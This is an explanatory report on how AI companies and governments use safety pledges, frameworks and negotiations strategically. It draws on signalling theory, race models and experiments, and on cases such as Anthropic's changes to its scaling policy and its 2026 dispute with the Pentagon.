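# Strategic use of AI safety commitments and negotiations by companies and states

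## What does it mean to use a safety commitment strategically?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise to do or not do something to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI models. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made many such promises, some alone, some jointly, and some in talks between states. They range from a company's rules for testing its next model to proposals that the whole industry slow down.

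A safety commitment can also benefit whoever makes it. A company may win customers or investors by looking careful, and a government may open talks partly to gain time. A claim that the commitment is fake needs separate evidence, though people often make that claim after noticing such a benefit.

### The actors and the race between them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google are the clearest cases, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI competing against them. Money is the obvious reason they care about being ahead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to multi-billion-dollar valuations and growing pay packages, and argues that fierce competition may distort how a company weighs the benefits of caution against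 its drawbacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can do more than a trailing one to move the industry toward safer practice, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right, a developer could want to lead for safety reasons, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a desire for revenue.

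Smaller competitors train weaker models or build products on other companies' models. They have less money for compliance and a harder time raising more, so a rule that barely affects a large developer may hurt them badly.

Governments care because they expect AI to decide economic and military strength. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Governments also have to answer to voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

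Outside evaluators test models and check developers' safety practices. They include private nonprofits such as METR and Transluce and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators also have interests to protect, since they need access that only developers can grant and a reputation for independence that such access might damage. Conrad Stosz of Transluce raised this worry in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, saying that many evaluators want to work inside the labs but that the terms of entry are still unclear.

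The race matters here because it changes what a promise costs. A company or state may value safety and still believe that slowing down would leave it behind, in which case conduct that is rational for each need not produce the safety that would be best for all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out this problem and adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can pull the other way. There is some theory behind that caveat. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one company supplies a language model and several firms compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, the party that most resembles a frontier developer, could invest too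 little, because it did not collect the full value of its safety work. (The model concerns harms such as toxicity and misinformation, so it may not carry over to catastrophes.)

### Five forms of commitment

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining filters against dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft for such models. The company writes the policy and can change it. The July 2026 version was the ninth since September 2023.

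Companies can also make a joint voluntary pledge to a government. In 2023 a group of them made eight commitments to the White House, including one to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the results. They also report that the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the first wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without having any model the pledge covered.

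A conditional commitment binds only if others make or keep the same promise. In its framework, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It would delay its own development until it could match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds.

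This replaced a stricter policy that included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional promise "massive". That seems fair, because the later promise leaves the company free to continue in the situation where stopping would hurt it most.

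Proposing a binding law means asking the state to oblige everyone. Amodei's essay of November 2026 outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Such a proposal is a commitment only in the loose sense that it ties the proposer to supporting a rule they would also have to obey. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to follow parts of his proposal voluntarily.

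Finally, states negotiate with each other. Amodei notes with approval that in September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A government may gain from holding talks whether they end in a treaty, a declaration or nothing.

Four joint commitments come up again and again in the debate:

- July 2023: seven companies made the White House voluntary commitments; eight more joined that September and Apple in July 2024, by Wang and colleagues' account.
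- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, which focused heavily on AI safety, gained 28 signatories at a summit in the United Kingdom, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.
- May 2024: AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits.

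The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a set of safety commitments that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published in 2024.

### Strategic use and its three main aims

A company or state uses a safety commitment strategically when it makes the commitment at least partly for its effect on rivals, regulators or the public, apart from the safety it promises. The definition also covers negotiations.

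Public credit is the most familiar aim. Researchers call it ethics-washing when ethics becomes, in the words of *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The company publishes principles, but product plans and release dates determine what it does. Governments gain credit too. When Apple joined the 2023 commitments, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described them as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", although no one was monitoring whether the companies kept them. Trump signed the 2026 Accord five weeks before midterm elections, while his administration was under pressure over AI safety and data centres.

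Another aim is to divide rivals. A wedge strategy is an offer or agreement meant to separate rivals or prevent them from combining. It works when only some of them can accept the terms, or when one of them gains more from a separate deal than from holding out with the rest. A split among rivals is not enough to show that someone used a wedge strategy. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the Accord. This divided the industry into signatories and non-signatories, but nothing in the public account suggests that anyone intended the split.

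The remaining aim is to delay competitors. A company can support rules or practices that burden others more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. If the company gets regulation to serve the leading firms over the public, the result is regulatory capture. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, described a version that needs no regulation, in which the largest companies present themselves as the safest bet, investors and chipmakers favour them, and smaller firms end up behind a "moat". Asked about such motives, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had called for regulation for several years. Its framework also asks that rules spare smaller developers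 unnecessary burdens. Neither point settles what Anthropic's motives are, because a company with a long-term commercial plan might also advocate regulation for years, but that record is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented its concern for the occasion.

### Why strategic does not mean insincere

Whether a commitment is strategic depends on why someone made it. Whether it is insincere depends on whether they mean to keep it, or, for a negotiation, whether they want an agreement. A promise can easily be strategic and sincere at once. Amodei openly describes one such practice. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible policy, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in the policy. This is pressure on rivals, applied on purpose, and it gives Anthropic an edge in hiring. It also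 spreads the policy, if Amodei's account is accurate. (It is the account of an interested party.)

Motives for safety commitments are usually mixed. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a share offering, as Outlook India noted in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) even presents it as a merit of the plan that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. A sincere advocate has good reason to design the plan this way, because few companies would accept one that required every leading company to lose money, though the design could also be read as an admission of self-interest.

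The journalist Reed Albergotti, who has covered corporate claims for years, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". His article, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical because he thinks it makes building dangerous AI look acceptable. Sincerity therefore doesn't answer every criticism. How much a pledge reduces risk depends on what people do because of it, so even self-interested actions can have benefits. An evaluator whom a company lets in to please investors can still find a dangerous flaw, and a law that hurts small firms can still prevent an accident.

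Refusing a pledge or opposing a rule can also be strategic. Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, at a time when AI was a major driver of American economic growth. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained of excessive alarmism and said companies could choose to pace themselves. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, so a binding limit on training could plausibly cut its sales. Huang did sign the voluntary Accord. As with Amodei, none of this shows that either man was insincere. Albergotti called the view that safety is a mere commercial tactic a "convenient line" for some in the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors.

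### The problem of inference

Observers can see a pledge, but they have to guess the motive. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for OpenAI, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, as Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). A company that feared its own models would want to make this promise, but so would one that cared only about its reputation, because staying silent after its main rival had spoken would have looked bad.

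A pledge is better evidence of a company's sincerity when sincere companies are much more likely to make it than opportunistic ones, which keep a promise only as long as doing so benefits them. A promise that is hard to fake is therefore better evidence than an eloquent one. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and that 90% of sincere companies would make a certain pledge. If 80% of opportunists would make it too, hearing the pledge should raise the observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to about 53%. If only 20% of opportunists would make it, the estimate should rise to about 82%.

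Broken or withdrawn promises are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic explained the end of its pause commitment as a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. A company could well reach that conclusion sincerely, but it would also be useful to an opportunistic one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the older commitments had been very good for safety, partly because Anthropic had treated breaking them as a serious matter. Mowshowitz concluded that without those commitments, outsiders could only choose whether to trust the company's leaders.

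## How can a pledge or a negotiation bring an advantage?

### When words are believable

A pledge brings an advantage only if it changes what other people do, and they have little reason to change anything if they learn nothing from it. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has the same direct consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true. Listeners can still learn from cheap talk, but Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that how much they learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from theirs.

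In their model, one party knows a fact and the other must act on it. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed any number it heard, the developer would understate the danger, so exact reports are worthless. The developer can still credibly report less precisely, by saying whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, 0.85 or 0.35. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of 0.7 gain nothing by lying. Once the gap between what the two parties want reaches 0.25, even this report stops being credible and the regulator learns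 nothing.

A company's general statement that it takes catastrophic risk seriously is cheap talk. To interpret it, the listener has to know what the company would gain or lose by being believed. A company's warning about its own product looks credible if it invites restrictions the company doesn't want. But if the company would benefit from strict rules, as critics allege Anthropic would, its warnings deserve as much skepticism as another company's reassurances.

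Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why some acts persuade when words don't. In his model, employers cannot see which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree, and a degree takes less effort for able people. If the degree is demanding enough, only able applicants will find the higher wage for graduates worth the work. Employers can then infer ability from degrees, even if studying teaches nothing useful. The degree works as a costly signal because it takes more effort for less able applicants. If it took everyone the same effort, employers could learn nothing about ability from it, however hard it was.

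Outsiders also learn little about a developer's motives from its safety spending. Even an opportunistic developer would pay for better protection against theft, because it wants to keep thieves away from its models. Holding back a finished and profitable model because of a worrying test result would be better evidence of its motives, unless the publicity made up for the lost sales.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two kinds of costly signal a government can send. It can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands by making it harmful to back down later, typically through a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this carried a greater risk of war. They never bluffed with either kind of signal, which puzzled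 Fearon because real leaders do send half-hearted signals.

Most safety commitments are attempts by a company or state to tie its own hands. A company gives up little when it publishes a danger threshold. The commitment starts to bind when a model crosses the threshold, because the company must then either act or let people see that it has not. How strongly it binds depends on whether customers, staff and officials would notice a failure to act and care about it. Sunk costs, such as money already spent on safety research, don't depend on an audience in this way, but they leave the company free to release whatever it likes.

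### A worked example

A purely self-interested company will keep a pledge only if it expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains credit worth 10 by signing a pledge, loses 6 by keeping it, and loses 40 if it is caught breaking it. Keeping the pledge yields 10 − 6 = 4. Breaking it yields 10 − 40p on average, where p is the chance of detection, so the company does better by breaking it when p is below 15%. With a 5% chance of detection, signing and cheating yields 8 on average. With a 20% chance, it yields only 2, so the company does better to keep its word.

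| Change to the example | Keeping yields | Breaking pays better if detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 15% |
| Penalty falls from 40 to 20 | 4 | 30% |
| Penalty rises from 40 to 120 | 4 | 5% |
| Cost of keeping falls from 6 to 3 | 7 | 7.5% |
| Credit rises from 10 to 20 | 14 | 15% |

A company does better by keeping its pledge when the chance of being caught breaking it exceeds the cost of keeping it divided by the penalty. Better detection and larger penalties can substitute for each other, because only the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty matters. The credit for signing doesn't affect the threshold, since the company gets it whether or not it complies. More praise for signing should therefore attract more signatories without making any of them more likely to comply.

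A strict pledge can attract companies that plan to break it. If keeping the pledge costs 12, a company that keeps it loses 2 overall. A company interested only in credit will then sign only if it expects to get away with cheating, which leaves it better off as long as the chance of detection is below 25%. The other signatories will be companies that value safety enough to accept the loss, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two groups apart.

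A company can also withdraw openly, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Suppose the damage to its reputation lowers its payoff by 5, and it withdraws before spending anything on compliance. Its net payoff is then 5, compared with 4 if it had complied. Better detection does not help here because the withdrawal is already public.

Mistaken accusations also weaken a pledge. If outsiders wrongly accuse compliant companies with probability q, and the accusation also reduces their payoff by 40, then keeping the pledge yields only 4 − 40q. Cheating then yields more whenever p − q is below 15 percentage points, so a monitor that accused every company would not deter cheating.

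### Talks that need no agreement

A party can often benefit from a negotiation even if it produces no agreement. Fred Iklé called such benefits side-effects in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). Talks keep the parties in contact and can substitute for violence. Each side learns what the other wants and knows. A government can also use talks to deceive an opponent, make propaganda or influence third parties such as allies. Iklé did not regard all of this as bad faith, since side-effects can arise by accident and a government that wants a treaty may still welcome the intelligence it gains from the talks.

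Stalling makes sense for a party that expects better terms later but would lose them by walking out now. In *False Negotiations*, Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013) simulated this situation with 19 pairs of students. One student in each pair played a high-tech company and the other a government agency. They bargained by instant message over a grant and local hiring rules for a plant expansion, in three 20-minute sessions over a week. In ten pairs, both sides scored best by agreeing. In the other nine, the company player learned privately that the agency's negotiator would soon retire and be replaced by someone easier to deal with. That player did best if the talks continued without a deal, and worst if the agency lost patience and turned to a competitor. The researchers did not suggest any tactics to the players.

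Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached agreement, compared with two of the nine false ones. The false negotiators took an average of 33 seconds to reply, compared with 20 for the sincere company players. They took 27 minutes to make a concrete offer, compared with 17, and sent half as many messages about the terms. They cited invented constraints, such as duties to shareholders, about three times per negotiation, compared with 0.4 times for sincere players. Four of the nine used a representative who had no power to sign, which no sincere player did. But the false negotiators talked more about cooperation, making an average of 5.4 statements about it, compared with 2.2.

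The agency players mostly failed to notice when a company's negotiator was false. On a five-point scale, they rated the company's wish for "no agreement at all" at 2.2 when facing a false negotiator and 2.0 when facing a sincere one. However, they rated false negotiators worse on all 14 scales of feeling and attitude, finding them, for example, more frustrating and less professional.

This one small study cannot establish that false negotiators are undetectable, because with so few raters, a modest ability to spot them could have gone unnoticed. Governments also have intelligence services and years of experience with each other, which the students lacked. The mixture of delay and warm words seems more likely to carry over, because any staller has to prevent a deal while keeping the other side at the table. Each sign still has innocent explanations. A slow reply from a government, for example,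 may only mean that its ministries disagree, so Glozman and colleagues advise looking for several signs that build up.

### What two centuries of wartime talks show

The student experiment assigned people a motive, but nobody can observe the motives of real negotiators, which makes insincerity hard to count. To address this problem, Eric Min studied 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Words of War*. He recorded whether the belligerents were talking on each day, and whether outsiders had pushed for each of the 189 periods of talks.

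Min's argument resembles Spence's. An offer to talk can look like weakness, so without outside pressure a government tends to make one only when it wants a settlement. When a third party insists on talks, a government that agrees looks much less weak, and one that refuses looks like the obstacle to a settlement. Talks held under pressure are therefore likely to include more parties that do not want a deal.

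Talks that the belligerents arranged themselves ended the war in 34% of cases, compared with 14.5% for talks that outsiders pressed on them. After 1945, when international institutions made such pressure easier to apply, belligerents talked on 28% of war days, up from 11%, and outsiders prompted two-thirds of the talks, up from under a quarter. Before 1945, talks were more likely to begin when the fighting had clearly turned in one side's favour, but Min found no significant link between the two after that. In both periods, talks were more likely to produce a settlement if they were held while the fighting was clearly moving in one side's favour.

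One objection is that outsiders may intervene in the wars that are hardest to end, so their talks fail even when everyone is sincere. Min replies that half of 151 recorded diplomatic interventions after 1945 came in the first third of the war, and that they did not cluster in wars over graver issues. This weakens the objection but does not remove it. A low success rate also doesn't show which side was stalling, or when. Min recounts that Russian and Polish delegates bargained sincerely in 1919 but failed to reach a deal. When the two sides met again in Minsk thirteen months later, each made demands it expected the other to reject, because both wanted to see who would win the battle for Warsaw.

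Failed talks can leave a war changed. Min compared the 60 days before and after 143 failed periods of talks and found that the fighting tended to shift towards the side that had been attacked, mostly after the first failure. The average change in how lopsided recent fighting had been was roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation. Min's explanation is that the attacker has prepared for war and the target has not, so a lull helps the target mobilise. When Min inserted imaginary talks at random dates, no such shift appeared, so the passage of time alone is an unlikely cause. (Random dates are an imperfect comparison, though, since real belligerents may choose to talk when their fortunes are already about to turn.)

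A party can also use talks to shift blame. Min writes that in late October 1948 Israel's delegation helped draft a United Nations resolution calling for a pullback and a negotiated peace, which it expected the Arab states to reject. They did, and were criticized for it while Israel kept advancing in the Negev. An AI developer or state could similarly offer a limit that it knew its rivals would refuse, although a sincere party might make the same offer in the hope that they would accept.

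Two months of quiet helps an army bring up troops, but AI rivals go on developing while they talk unless they have agreed to stop. Talks therefore gain time mainly for a party that would otherwise have faced a restriction or some other response. Min's point about pressure applies more easily to AI, because it concerns what an offer reveals and does not depend on armies. By that reasoning, signing the White House Accord in September 2026, when the public was demanding action on AI, is weaker evidence of commitment than an offer nobody had asked for.

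### Pledges between racing rivals

A company that wants to keep a pledge may still break it for fear that its rivals will break theirs. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled this as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost, or unsafely, at no cost and, in the main example, at 1.5 times the speed. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that works unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. The researchers simulated a population of developers who tend to copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

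With those numbers, if the chance of disaster is below a third, two developers do better when both work unsafely than when both work safely. If the chance is above about 78%, self-interest is enough to make safe work spread. Between those two values, both developers would gain if both worked safely, but unsafe work spreads because a safe developer loses the prize to an unsafe one.

Han and colleagues then let players make a commitment before racing. It takes effect only if both agree, and a player who breaks it loses speed as a punishment. Players who refuse to commit and then work unsafely count as "honest", since they promised nothing. "Dishonest" players commit but work unsafely anyway, hoping to exploit partners who are careful only under an agreement. The system depends on players who commit conditionally. They work safely with anyone who has also committed, punish those who then cheat,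 and work unsafely against anyone who refused, so refusal brings no head start.

These punishers became the most common type across much of the middle range of risk, and players did less unsafe work than when they could punish but not commit. At low risk, the honest unsafe players took over, which is the better outcome in this model. Cheaters persisted when punishment was inefficient, for example when it slowed the punisher as much as the cheater. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results.

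The model assumes that players always know who has cheated, which favors pledges. It also understates the danger, because a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. "Better" therefore means better for the two developers, and a race that suits them both may be terrible for everyone else. The model also leaves out the public credit for signing, which in the real world would give dishonest players a further reason to join.

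Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with human players. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, recruited online, who each played a company. A safe choice moved the player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After at least five rounds, the player in front won a prize worth £2. The more often the winner had chosen the unsafe option, the greater their risk of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

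Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, choosing the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both groups. Their general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time.

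The result in the title came from exploratory analysis and is fragile. In the fullest statistical model, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). This held only after rounds in which both players had chosen safely, and it lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After rounds in which only the player had chosen the unsafe option, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

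The rival's last move was a better predictor. When the player's own last choice had been safe, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one (p = 0.002). But in the preregistered type of model, neither the rival's move (p = 0.057) nor race position (p = 0.064) was significant at the usual 5% level. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that none of these associations shows causation.

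The experiment gives modest support to the idea that unsafe conduct spreads between rivals, and less to the idea that falling behind produces it. Frontier developers have vastly more than £2 at stake, and they can only estimate each other's progress, whereas the participants saw it on a screen. If imitation does drive unsafe choices, a believable pledge might interrupt it, but the experiment did not test this because participants had no way to make promises.

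### Four tests for a commitment

The theory and the evidence suggest four questions to ask about any safety commitment or offer of talks by a company or a state.

A safety promise is close to cheap talk if an opportunist would lose very little by making it. But how much a company gives up doesn't prove its motives either way. An opportunist may accept a large loss to gain credit worth even more, and a developer that was already careful gives up almost nothing by promising to stay that way.

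A promise is less binding when the promiser can easily get out of it. A policy that a company can rewrite alone binds it less than a contract, and a contract usually binds it less than a law. Similarly, talks bind a party less if it can leave without penalty once it has the delay or publicity it wanted. But an exit can be sensible when knowledge of the risks is changing quickly, and tied hands can be dangerous, as Fearon's model illustrates. A later withdrawal also does not reveal what the promiser intended at the start, just as the failure at Minsk does not show that the delegates of 1919 were pretending.

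The burden of a pledge may fall unequally. Suppose that rivals in the worked example must match the pledge, and that their resulting delay is worth 5 to the company. Keeping the pledge then yields 9, so the company would comply even if it did not care about safety. This test identifies who benefits, which helps in deciding whose claims to examine closely, but it cannot show that anyone made the burden unequal on purpose. Almost every rule burdens some parties more than others, and one that weighs most on the least careful developers may be working as it should.

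Finally, it matters whether outsiders can check that a promise is kept. In the worked example, the temptation to cheat depends on the chance of detection, and Han and colleagues assume in their model that players can identify cheats. A promise that nobody can check deserves little credit in advance, though the promiser may have a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as keeping a dangerous technique from thieves. Checking also cannot show that a promise was worth making, because a company can openly keep a trivial one. And if the chance of detection is above 15%, the self-interested company in the example complies as faithfully as a sincere one, so its good record is little evidence of how it would behave without monitoring.

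## What do AI companies gain from being seen as careful?

The worked example used a number for the credit a company gets from signing a pledge. In practice, that credit has to come from people who treat a company better because they think it is careful, such as engineers choosing an employer, customers, investors, and lawmakers deciding whether to regulate. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which has built its brand around safety, so the evidence may be a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google could gain.

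### Recruits and the "race to the top"

Few people can do frontier AI research, and some of them worry about what they are building. A company they trust may be able to hire them without outbidding every other company. Hiring is central to what Amodei calls the race to the top. Anthropic would publish safety techniques for others to adopt, inform the public about risks, and attract talented people with its responsible practices. Other companies would then have to match those practices to compete for staff. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks customers and the media sometimes exert the same pressure.

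The theory therefore relies on competitive gain. Anthropic benefiting from its reputation is consistent with the theory, but it would be a serious problem for the theory if Anthropic benefited and its rivals changed nothing.

The evidence that rivals do change comes from Anthropic itself. In the November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that some recruits told the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that once a few had done this, the rivals' interest in Anthropic's practices grew "almost without fail". Amodei doesn't name the practices or the rivals there, and becoming interested in a practice is a weaker response than adopting it. The closest public case is Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, made on the same day as Amodei's, but that looks more like a response to publicity than to job candidates.

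The theory also implies that a practice stops giving Anthropic an edge once everyone has copied it. Awkwardly, the company therefore gains most from practices that rivals find hard to copy, which are the least likely to spread.

Some independent data on recruitment comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Its analysis, reported by Fortune (2025), found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Of the staff Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% stayed for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

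Engineers clearly liked working at Anthropic, but these figures don't show why. SignalFire expected some movement towards a "hot new startup", and DeepMind, which lacked a comparable reputation for caution, kept nearly as many people. Money is another explanation, especially for later recruits. An employee who received $100,000 in Anthropic shares in 2023 would have had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). The same article, citing Axios, reports that Amodei worried that new hires were coming for the pay instead of the mission.

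Anthropic's prospectus, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, is better evidence that safety attracted at least some staff. In it, the company warns that employees who joined because of its safety commitments may suffer "disillusionment" and "a loss of trust in leadership" if they think it is not living up to its values, as NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports. A company is legally answerable for its prospectus and has little reason to boast in a list of risks, although such lists also include remote possibilities. The warning also suggests that these employees help hold the company to its commitments, because they would notice a broken promise and could leave.

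### Users and the dispute with the Defense Department

Most customers cannot test a model's safety themselves, so they may rely on its maker's reputation. Some may also want to support a company whose conduct they approve of. The closest thing to a test of this came in early 2026, when Anthropic was renegotiating a contract with the US Defense Department and refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

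On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using the company's products in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic losing its contract.

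Claude overtook ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time that week, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up each day (Fortune, 2026). The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the app had around 4 million daily users at the start of the year, 5 million at the start of February and 11.3 million on 2 March, according to ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*.

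If the number of users had kept growing at January's rate of 25% a month, it would have reached about 6.3 million by 2 March, roughly 5 million fewer than the actual number. The dispute is only one possible cause of the difference. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign in February that promised to keep Claude free of advertising, and Gizmodo credits both the campaign and the dispute with bringing in users. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some ChatGPT users were boycotting OpenAI over its Pentagon contract. People who left ChatGPT in protest needed another chatbot, and may have chosen Claude whatever they thought of Anthropic's safety work.

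The boycott is also odd if users were judging the safeguards themselves, because the department had agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's in its deal with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Users may have doubted that OpenAI's limits would hold. Or they may have rewarded Anthropic for openly fighting the government, in which case a public confrontation does more for a company's reputation than the wording of its promises.

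Downloads also don't measure sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News. The dispute did not stop the company's growth, but that doesn't mean it helped. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

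Growth then slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz points to models that people disliked, an impressive rival from OpenAI and possibly seasonal effects. Anthropic had not become noticeably less cautious in those months, so product quality probably affects its sales more than its reputation for safety does.

### What the dispute cost

Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the company could afford to lose those contracts. The greater danger was losing businesses that worked for the Pentagon or feared trouble with the government. In a court filing, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as The Standard's *Anthropic executives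 say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports. Hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk from defense work alone. ArcaMax reports that a lawyer for the company told the court that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing, and that a financial company had paused talks on a $50 million contract.

The party making these claims was asking a court for relief, so it had a strong incentive to emphasise the harm. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and June, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. The loss of the Pentagon's own business is more certain. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

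The courts have split. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September, in a separate case about a different rule, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the designation depended on what the company did, not why (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

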